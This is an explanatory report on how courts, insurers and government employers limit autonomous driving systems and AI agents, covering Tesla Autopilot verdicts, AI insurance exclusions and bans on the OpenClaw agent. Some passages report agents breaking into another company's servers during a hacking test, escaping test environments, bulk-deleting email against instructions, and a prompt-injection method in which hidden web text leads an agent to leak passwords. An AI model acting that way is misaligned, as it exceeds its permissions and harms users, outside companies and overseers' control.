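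In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

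McGee's share of the fault therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. It did not reduce the punitive damages, which were larger than the entire loss, because even a driver who is mostly to blame for a crash is not responsible for how a company designed and sold its system.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in arguing for Tesla:

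- geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The first two are limits on autonomy. If the verdict stands, a manufacturer that sells driver assistance without them risks paying damages for leaving them out, even though no American regulator required them in 2019.

Tesla blames McGee alone. The Chamber adds that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety technology if each feature they offer exposes them to claims that they should have offered more. This concern is fair for automatic braking, which can stop a car for hazards that aren't there. It is less convincing for the other two features, because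 General Motors had been selling a system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped freeways since 2017.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes. The cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

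Chinese courts now have a similar rule for dividing compensation. Under the top court's September guidance on AI disputes, a victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer when the driver's fault and a defect in a car with driver assistance together cause the harm. *读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026), an explainer from the business outlet Yicai, reports that each pays according to its responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine their shares. According to the court's commentary, this helps victims when the driver is poor and the insurance too small. This rule also comes from older law, an article of China's Civil Code that covers harm of any kind.

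### Who answers at Levels 3 and 4

A Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road, so is harder to blame for a crash that happens before any request to take over. Germany, Britain and China all shift some responsibility away from the driver, but in different ways.

| | Germany | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of the person at the wheel, Level 3 | Take over on request, or when the need is obvious | Take over on request | Take over on request |
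| Who compensates the victim | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault; the driver too, unless they prove they were not at fault | The insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | Whoever is responsible under ordinary traffic law; the maker or seller for a defect |
| Who answers for traffic violations while the system drives | The driver, if they neglect the duty above | The authorised company, through regulatory sanctions | The carmaker, under a draft law |
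| Level 4 with no driver | The keeper, who must provide a technical supervisor | A licensed operator | National rules unsettled; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager pays first |

Germany changed its old system least. The keeper, usually the owner, has been liable without fault since 1909, so a victim does not have to find out whether the person or the software was driving. In 2017 legislators allowed drivers of highly automated cars to take their attention off the road, and doubled the keeper's maximum liability for deaths and injuries caused while the software was driving to €10 million. A 2021 law allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Each needs a technical supervisor, a person who can shut the vehicle down remotely and approve a manoeuvre when it gets stuck.

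Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it. The Act uses this test instead of the SAE levels. Someone who could take over is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, unless they ignore a request to take over. An authorised company, often the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for the driving. The government has aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

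China's national rules are still provisional. Under the September guidance, courts are to apply ordinary traffic and product law until legislators write something specific. Drivers and manufacturers share liability only for assisted cars, and the law professor Zhang Li has said that an automated car has no driver to share it with. Zhang thinks the people inside might still have some duty to supervise. Yicai reported in August 2026 that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would make carmakers answer for violations that occur while automated driving is active.

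Under all three systems someone is always answerable, more often a company once the car no longer needs constant attention. China also keeps the risk small through tight operating limits. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for public roads. Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) lists limits of 50 km/h for a Changan sedan in Chongqing and 80 km/h for an Arcfox sedan in Beijing, on designated stretches of highway and urban expressway. Both cars' automated systems work only in congested traffic and cannot change lanes, according to *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025). The United Nations regulation on such systems allows up to 130 km/h, although some carmakers have since abandoned Level 3.

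### Software without a driver

Most AI agents have neither a driver nor a keeper, so liability for their mistakes depends more on general law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends liability without fault to software, including AI. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If a manufacturer defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their later updates introduce, which matters for systems that change every few weeks.

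The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to reduce what it owes by blaming a supervising human. When a defect and another person's mistake together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes the bystander full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the other person. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed all of the victims' compensatory damages, not 33%. However, European courts usually award much less for a death, and the directive provides no punitive damages. If the injured person is the one who was supposed to be supervising, courts may reduce the payment for that person's own fault.

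The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If an AI agent sends a family's savings to a fraudster, the family would have to rely on contract law, negligence law or its bank. This leaves a large gap for agents, because many of the actions that regulators want humans to approve are payments.

California is using older and broader laws against OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. KQED reports that the agents had instructions to hack, but not to attack another company's servers. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for being a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested models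 it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

Foreseeability is central to the case. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, a company could not defend itself by arguing that nobody told the agents to do what they did, and the many earlier incidents would count against it. This would push laboratories to restrict what agents can access during tests and to have people watch them. But no court has ruled on the claims, and one state's consumer law is an uncertain basis for a general rule about AI agents.

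### Is the human a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares these people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect its passengers, except that they protect the machine's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practiced after years of relying on automation. Public discussion then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

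A later case supports the argument even more strongly. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

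Elish's objection has less force against Wang, who got drunk and had fitted a device to defeat the safeguard. 看看新闻KNEWS's *男子醉酒开辅助驾驶却睡着了 被判危险驾驶罪* (2026) describes a Chongqing case in which the objection is harder to answer. A man who had drunk beer with lunch asked his car by voice for a law firm, and the navigation chose a different one in another province. He fell asleep at the wheel on an expressway, and after several minutes of warnings the car stopped itself in the overtaking lane. On appeal he blamed defects in the car and challenged the manufacturer's data. The court found that he had started the driver assistance himself and that the warnings had worked, so it upheld his sentence of a month's detention. The verdict seems right, since he chose to drive after drinking, but a defendant in his position has to contest records that belong to a company with its own interest in the outcome.

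Chinese commentators disagree about how much blame manufacturers deserve. After a court in Wuhan convicted another drunk driver, the car blogger Wu Pei argued that manufacturers and the media had helped blur the difference between assistance and full automation. Zeng Qinglin, a car company executive, replied that the problem was drivers' disregard for the law, as 快科技's *奕境总经理谈首例醉驾智驾获刑案* (2026) reports. Both can be right, and Chinese law increasingly reflects both views. The September guidance allows consumers to sue over misleading claims about automation and courts to demand driving data from manufacturers. From January 2027, assistance systems must also meet a mandatory safety standard that covers data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

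The best answer to Elish is to match responsibility to control, as Britain does by giving users immunity. Shared fault is only a partial answer, because courts can split damages between parties but can't split a criminal conviction. It also leaves in place the incentive from the formula above, since a human who prevents no accidents can still save the manufacturer money. Liability law can therefore produce a supervisor who is there mainly to take the blame. To prevent that, courts have to treat poor supervision as a product defect, which is roughly what the plaintiffs in *Benavides* asked the jury to do.

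### Where enforcement is weak

These rules only change behaviour if people expect them to be enforced. In the Hangzhou and Wuhan cases, police found the sleeping drivers because the cars had stopped and passers-by had called. Drunk drivers whose cars take them all the way home leave little evidence. Chinese courts received more than 230,000 dangerous-driving cases in 2025 (魏, 2026, *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例*), so the ordinary offence is often prosecuted, but that total doesn't measure how many people sleep while using driver assistance and are never caught.

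The guiding case also did not deter at least one driver in the city where it arose. In October 2026 a man surnamed Mao left a car park in Hangzhou after drinking, set a route home and turned on the assistance. He then climbed into the back seat to sleep, according to 章 and 金 (2026) in *辅助驾驶≠自动驾驶！杭州一男子醉驾“放手”开车被依法追责*. The car travelled five or six kilometres before its software detected that nobody was responding and stopped it. A court sentenced him to detention in November. One case cannot show that deterrence has failed in general.

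Manufacturers can often avoid a public verdict by settling. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a fire engine. The settlement avoided a jury trial and its terms are confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The cost of settling still gives manufacturers some reason to take care, but other companies learn little from a settlement about which designs a jury would condemn.

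The pressure weakens further when evidence is hard to obtain and cases take years. Electrek reports that the judge in *Benavides* penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still open. In that time, a company can redesign its software many times and try to change the law. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

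The penalties may also be too small to matter to large AI companies. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a thousandth of the punitive damages against Tesla. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its agents might cost the company more than any fine. In China, the named cases all ended with a driver being punished, and none required a court to decide whether a carmaker should pay.

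## Why do insurers restrict cover for autonomous systems?

A company that owes damages for harm its machine caused usually expects an insurer to pay them. If no insurer will cover the machine, the company must accept the risk or reduce it, for example by going back to having a person approve large payments. Insurers could therefore limit autonomy in any country with a commercial insurance market, whatever its government thinks of AI.

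An insurer can charge more when an AI agent pays invoices on its own, or make cover conditional on a precaution such as keeping logs. It can cap what it pays, which leaves the customer to bear the rest of a large loss. It can also write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. A customer who thinks autonomy is worth a higher price can pay it, but can't buy cover for a loss the insurer excludes.

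To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for agents that simplifies to

premium = *S* × *P* × *E* × *A* / (1 − *m*).

Here *S* is the cost of an incident, *P* its probability per unit of use, *E* the amount of use and *m* the insurer's profit margin. *A* adjusts for the system's safeguards, its sector and the risk of many claims at once. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents.

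Insurers normally estimate *P* from past claims, but AI agents have produced few. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the dedicated AI insurance products it catalogued had a published record of how its claims developed. Old claims also quickly become less useful when the software changes every few months. Robotaxi insurers have more data because Waymo has a long crash record.

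Insurers can sometimes judge a risk with little data. By the 1970s, American insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents accurately despite having seen very few. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to on-site inspections, and want insurers to test agents similarly, by measuring how often an agent fails in normal use and how badly it fails under attack. But an agent may change more between inspections than a reactor does.

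### When everyone's machine fails together

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each running an agent with a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects ten losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total varies little, with a standard deviation of about $3.2 million, and exceeds $20 million only about once in 600 years. A premium slightly above $1,000 per customer would then cover the claims.

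Now suppose all 10,000 agents use one model, which has a 0.1% chance a year of failing for everyone. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in a normal year and $10 billion in a bad one. It needs access to $10 billion to be able to pay those claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the cost is $500 million a year, or $50,000 per customer. No sensible customer would pay that to insure against a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million.

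This is correlated loss, in which many insured customers suffer losses at once from the same cause. For *n* customers who each face a loss *L* with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the total is

*L* √( *np*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] ),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two customers' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation in the example tenfold, to about $32 million.

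The real market lies between the two extremes. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But each offers several models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a rival's model as a backup. Leung and colleagues find that the collapse of a major model provider would not meet three of six traditional tests for an insurable risk, because the losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound and a sufficient premium would be unaffordable.

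Correlated claims can also start inside one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed and turn one error into thousands of identical claims.

Insurers have a reason to value human approval even if people are no better than the machine on average, because the machine's errors are correlated across companies. If reviewers at the 10,000 companies each had a 90% chance of catching the bad payment, the shared failure would cost about $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The saving would be much smaller if most reviewers missed the mistake because it looked plausible.

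### The three ISO exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. This ISO is unrelated to the international standards body with the same initials. The exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes wrongs such as libel. Insurance Journal gives descriptions from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

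- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for a company's products and completed work.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. That definition covers most agents, but also chatbots that only draft text. Trout and colleagues criticise it for grouping the two together, since their risks differ so much.

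These exclusions matter less for agents than their breadth suggests. If an agent pays a fraudster, for example, the loss is purely financial, and general liability insurance mostly doesn't cover such losses anyway. Cyber, crime and professional liability policies are more relevant, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out that several of them may still pay for AI losses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further than ISO, with an "absolute" exclusion for professional and management liability policies that removes cover for losses from almost any use of AI.

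Nobody has published a count of how many policies contain the ISO exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion does not necessarily use it. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expected rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion but said that an insurer with broad exclusions may lose customers to one without them.

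### Insurers respond to AI agents

Cyber insurers began reviewing their policies in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, name MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers doing so.

Most cyber policies are written for harm caused by an intruder or a disloyal employee. If a company's own agent deletes its customer records using a valid password, it may be unclear whether any "unauthorized access" took place. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* argues that insurers did not draft current policies with fully autonomous systems in mind. But Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) argues that existing cover will probably still apply where the agent causes a familiar event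 such as a data breach.

Speed is another concern. Lockton, a business insurance broker, warned in November that human safeguards are becoming less effective as agents carry out transactions on their own, and that insurers may underwrite and price such transactions differently (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Insurers have decades of claims data on mistaken payments, but it comes from offices where an employee might have noticed that something was wrong, so it probably understates the losses from an agent that pays within seconds.

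Other insurers see a market for covering AI agents. On 10 November, Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use them. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, says it covers situations that standard cyber and general liability policies miss. But insurers cap such cover tightly. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on dedicated AI policies at $50 million, a tenth or even a hundredth of what the largest companies will want.

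Marsh, another large broker, objects to broad exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes its chief executive, John Doyle, who said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" when there had been "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping cover available, but Studer's point is still a good one. If an employee sends a faulty contract that an AI system drafted, a court could attribute the loss to either, and an exclusion for anything "arising out of" AI might apply even though a person had approved the text.

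### Is human approval a condition of cover?

The public evidence doesn't show that insurers restrict cover because systems are autonomous. The ISO and Berkley exclusions apply to the use of AI whether or not anyone supervises it. Verisk's descriptions of the ISO exclusions include no exception for output that a person has approved. Berkley's exclusion also extends to a customer's own policies and procedures on AI, so a company accused of supervising its agent badly could lose cover for that claim too.

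Dedicated agent policies might contain such a condition, but most of the contracts that customers sign are private. Leung and colleagues therefore used marketing material and regulatory filings to study 26 products and exclusions, and they warn that a product page doesn't determine whether an insurer will pay a particular claim.

Human approval more clearly affects whether an insurer offers cover and what it charges. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers ask whether an agent recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight it has, and how often people overrule it. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC has companies' agents audited against its own standard and charges less to insure safer ones.

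A company's answers to an insurer's questions can become conditions of cover in practice. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois company's cyber policy because the company had said it used multi-factor authentication (a second check when someone logs in) but had not used it on all its systems. The company agreed to the cancellation. A business that tells its insurer that a person approves every payment, and later stops requiring that approval, could face the same problem.

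Insurers have also written clauses that come close to requiring human approval. Some crime policies pay for a fraudulent transfer only if an employee first called a known number to confirm the new bank details. Insurers could extend that rule to agents with little redrafting. But *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that companies should keep human oversight where it reduces losses and not as "a default liability shield". An insurer that followed this advice would require approval only for payments where it reduces losses.

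### Compulsory cover for automated vehicles

Motor insurers have less freedom, because governments require drivers or owners to buy their product and often restrict what it can leave out.

European Union law sets minimum motor insurance cover for injuries at about €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim. Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles also requires the keeper to insure the technical supervisor. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first. A 2018 law lets the insurer limit what it pays an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. Legislatures rarely spell out conditions of cover for autonomous machines, and this one concerns the software's upkeep rather than constant human attention, which would defeat the purpose of the car.

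China's compulsory motor insurance pays at most 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) per accident, but since 2018 national rules have required companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to have at least 5 million yuan (about $725,000) per vehicle in liability insurance or a guarantee. California's 2012 law on automated vehicles requires $5 million in insurance, a bond, or proof that the company can cover claims itself. China may have borrowed the number from California, but five million is also an obvious round number.

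Compulsory insurance protects victims but weakens insurers' power to restrain anyone. Insurers in Germany and China generally cannot turn down an applicant for compulsory motor cover. EU law also stops an insurer from refusing to pay a victim because the vehicle broke technical safety rules. Insurers have the most influence where the law requires cover but lets them refuse it. A start-up that wants to test robotaxis in California is close to that situation, whereas a company as rich as Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could insure itself. Insurers can exclude almost anything from cover for AI agents, but businesses can generally operate agents without cover.

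The Chinese state can also influence insurers directly. The finance ministry controls the country's largest property insurer, the People's Insurance Company of China. When many insurers avoided electric cars because of high claims, regulators opened a platform in January 2025 on which insurers could not refuse cover to owners. Regulators could do the same for robotaxis or AI agents, which makes insurance a weaker independent limit on autonomy in China than in the United States. There is little public evidence that Chinese insurers have excluded AI agents from cover, as some American insurers have.

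If such exclusions did appear in many countries, they would be poor evidence that each country had arrived at them independently, because insurers buy their own insurance from a small group of global reinsurers. Several of the American policies for AI agents that Leung and colleagues list depend on Munich Re or the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Lloyd's has already changed policies across borders. By 2020 it had required its members to state in their property policies whether they covered cyber losses. A similar requirement for AI agents would reach customers in dozens of countries without any government's involvement.

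### Whom does an exclusion restrain?

An exclusion can change an operator's behaviour only if the operator knows about it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing cover by revising definitions and forms, and that customers may discover this only when they make a claim. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that American insurers filed more than 40,000 forms of all kinds between January and 21 April 2026, and that 38% of the filings were exclusions. A small company that renews its policy without reading the changes will let its agent act as freely as before.

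Exclusions should also have less effect on operators that can easily absorb a loss or have little to lose. A large company can set up a captive, an insurer that it owns, to pay for its agents' mistakes. A start-up with $200,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so a 0.1% chance of a $1 million loss costs it $200 a year on average, not $1,000, and the victim bears the difference. Exclusions should have most effect on well-advised companies in between, which have substantial assets at risk but not enough to insure themselves.

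Until recently, insurance may have encouraged autonomy. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it fell under policies that didn't mention AI. Operators with such policies may have been covered for their agents' mistakes without paying extra or answering questions about supervision.

Evidence that insurers make customers more careful is mixed, even for ordinary cyber risks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. But careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm by improving security.

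New insurance policies for AI agents could also weaken human approval. A company that kept a reviewer only because it feared an uninsured loss could buy cover and dismiss the reviewer if the extra premium cost less than the reviewer's salary.

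## How do governments limit autonomy as buyers and employers?

A government can limit what machines do in its own offices without waiting for insurers, courts or legislators. As an employer, it can forbid staff to install particular software and discipline anyone who disobeys. A rule for the whole market takes longer, because officials must define which products it covers, consult the companies that sell them and find the users who ignore it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems still don't apply.

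A government's orders to its staff can take effect within days. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using technology from the AI company Anthropic after a dispute over military uses (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). By 2 March, the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products (Salcedo, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*, 2026). The order targeted a supplier, not autonomy, but a government could use the same power against any AI agent.

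When a government buyer acts quickly, it creates problems for offices that depend on the software. FedScoop found that NASA had used Anthropic's model for one chatbot and planned to use it for another, and that neither had a clear replacement.

A government can't direct its suppliers as it directs its employees, so it sets limits through contracts. An agency can refuse to buy any AI agent that doesn't ask for approval before each payment and keep a log that staff can read. A supplier that accepts these terms can lose the contract if it breaks them, and it may have to pass them on to its subcontractors. Such terms work best when the government is a large customer, since a company with few public contracts can decline them.

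### What OpenClaw could do

Many employers used these powers at about the same time in response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger put it online in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it got its present name in late January. Users send it requests through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can read their files, answer their email, run programs and install extensions. Krebs on Security (2026) cites accounts of developers who had it fix code and submit the changes while they were away from their desks.

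This combination of powers makes a simple attack possible. A stranger hides an instruction in a web page, and the user asks the agent to read the page. The agent may mistake the hidden text for part of its job and send the stranger the passwords stored on the computer. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, quotes a researcher who called the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this attack. An employer can remove the private data by keeping the agent off office computers, which is much easier than repairing the software.

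The agent also made mistakes when no one was attacking it. In late February Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, described how OpenClaw began deleting her email in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. Because an agent can fail to follow such an instruction, an employer's ban is more reliable in that it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

### Which bans are confirmed?

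Private employers acted first. Jason Grad, who runs a start-up with 20 employees, told them to keep the OpenClaw agent off company hardware and away from work accounts, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. He called it Clawdbot, so he probably wrote before the agent got its final name on 29 January.

By 8 February, South Korea's largest internet companies had followed. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) quotes a Kakao representative who confirmed a ban covering the company's internal network and work devices. Naver and Danggeun, a second-hand marketplace, reportedly did the same.

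The best-known restrictions are the least certain because the reporting on them relies on anonymous sources. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. According to its sources, some notices banned the agent even on personal phones that used the employer's network, while others only required approval before use. Several recipients had to report existing installations so that they could be checked and possibly removed. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

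| Date (2026) | Employer | Restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late January | Grad's start-up | Not on company hardware or with work accounts | His own message |
| By February | One team at Meta | Not on regular work laptops | An unnamed executive |
| By 8 February | Kakao | Not on its internal network or work devices | Company statement |
| By 8 February | Naver and Danggeun | Restricted inside the company | Press reports |
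| By 11 March | Chinese agencies, state companies and banks | Bans for some, prior approval for others | Unnamed people |
| By 16 March | Hong Kong government | Not on computers connected to government networks | A minister's public statement |

Later coverage made the Chinese case look firmer than it was. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* cites Bloomberg for the restrictions, but Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify them. The story rests on one report, however many outlets repeated it. That report is credible because several people described the notices in detail and official warnings appeared in the same week. Even if every detail is right, it is too simple to say that China banned OpenClaw, because some offices could still use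 it with permission.

China's official warnings about the AI agent OpenClaw are public, and they advise precautions rather than bans. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about badly configured copies of the agent, according to CGTN (2026). On 10 March the national cyber emergency team called its default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). A day later the database published "six dos and six don'ts", which include giving the agent as little access as possible (Caixin, 2026, *Tech Brief (March 12)*).

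Hong Kong's order is the clearest from a government. On 16 March, its technology secretary, Sun Dong, said the Digital Policy Office had reminded all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks, according to RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Hong Kong Digital Office* reports that, not long before, the office had given no instruction to stop using OpenClaw and had relied on the standing rule that departments assess the risks of any software before installing it.

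### Restrictions in Europe and the United States

The closest European counterpart is in the Netherlands, where the data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February. On 29 April, State Secretary Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, advised great restraint and told parliament that nobody should use such experimental agents on systems with confidential or privacy-sensitive data. This was advice to everyone rather than an order to civil servants.

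In February, the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff. Its technical support desk explained in an internal email, quoted in *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, that some features sent data off the device. A writing assistant that drafts a paragraph has little autonomy, so the Parliament was mainly limiting the movement of data rather than autonomy.

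Texas restricted AI by country of origin. On 26 January, Governor Greg Abbott added AI products linked to China to the list of technologies that state employees may not use on state devices (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026). Autonomy would not put an American agent with OpenClaw's powers on that list. No American federal agency or state appears to have publicly banned OpenClaw by name, although agencies can block software without announcing it.

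### Did everyone follow the same warnings?

The employers had access to much of the same information. Researchers published flaws in OpenClaw's code, and by March they had found malicious software in about 12% of the extensions on its public marketplace, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*. Warnings also spread quickly between countries. CGTN's report on the Chinese warning of 5 February mentions a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for these agents, that the American security company Wiz had disclosed three days earlier. Asia Business Daily's story on the Korean bans, *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You*, cites the same Chinese warning and Microsoft's doubts about the agent.

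The Korean companies could therefore have acted on the Chinese warning, but they had good reason to act without it. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information assets, and Korean companies had blocked the Chinese AI service DeepSeek a year earlier over data leaks. Grad's ban probably came before the first Chinese warning. An IT department that finds unvetted software with access to every file would normally remove it, whatever other employers do.

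Hong Kong's decision looks less independent because its government changed its position within days of the mainland alerts and the Bloomberg story. The Dutch state secretary openly relied on the Dutch regulator, so their statements count as one observation.

The OpenClaw bans are fairly good evidence that employers reached separate decisions from the same facts, but weaker evidence that they object to autonomy in general. OpenClaw was free software started by one developer, with poor default settings and no company responsible for it. An employer could ban it and still buy a better-protected agent with the same freedom to act.

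### How subsidies and bans coexisted

Chinese local governments were offering companies money to build on OpenClaw while the notices went out. Shenzhen's Longgang district sought comments on a draft policy that would provide up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and Wuxi also offered subsidies. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) places the local incentives before the emergency team's alert. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond very quickly to new technologies but that agents were spreading even faster.

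Each government office can act sensibly by its own standards while the government appears to contradict itself, partly because different officials gain and lose from AI agents. A district that attracts a successful start-up gets jobs and tax revenue, but if an agent leaks a state bank's customer records, the bank and the national security agencies bear most of the damage.

The two policies also cover different computers. A start-up that receives a subsidy can run OpenClaw on a rented server with no government files on it, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were selling that service by early February. In late March, a national standards committee published draft security guidelines that likewise advised individual users to run such agents in a protected cloud environment, away from everyday devices. The guidelines also advised users to require manual approval for high-risk actions.

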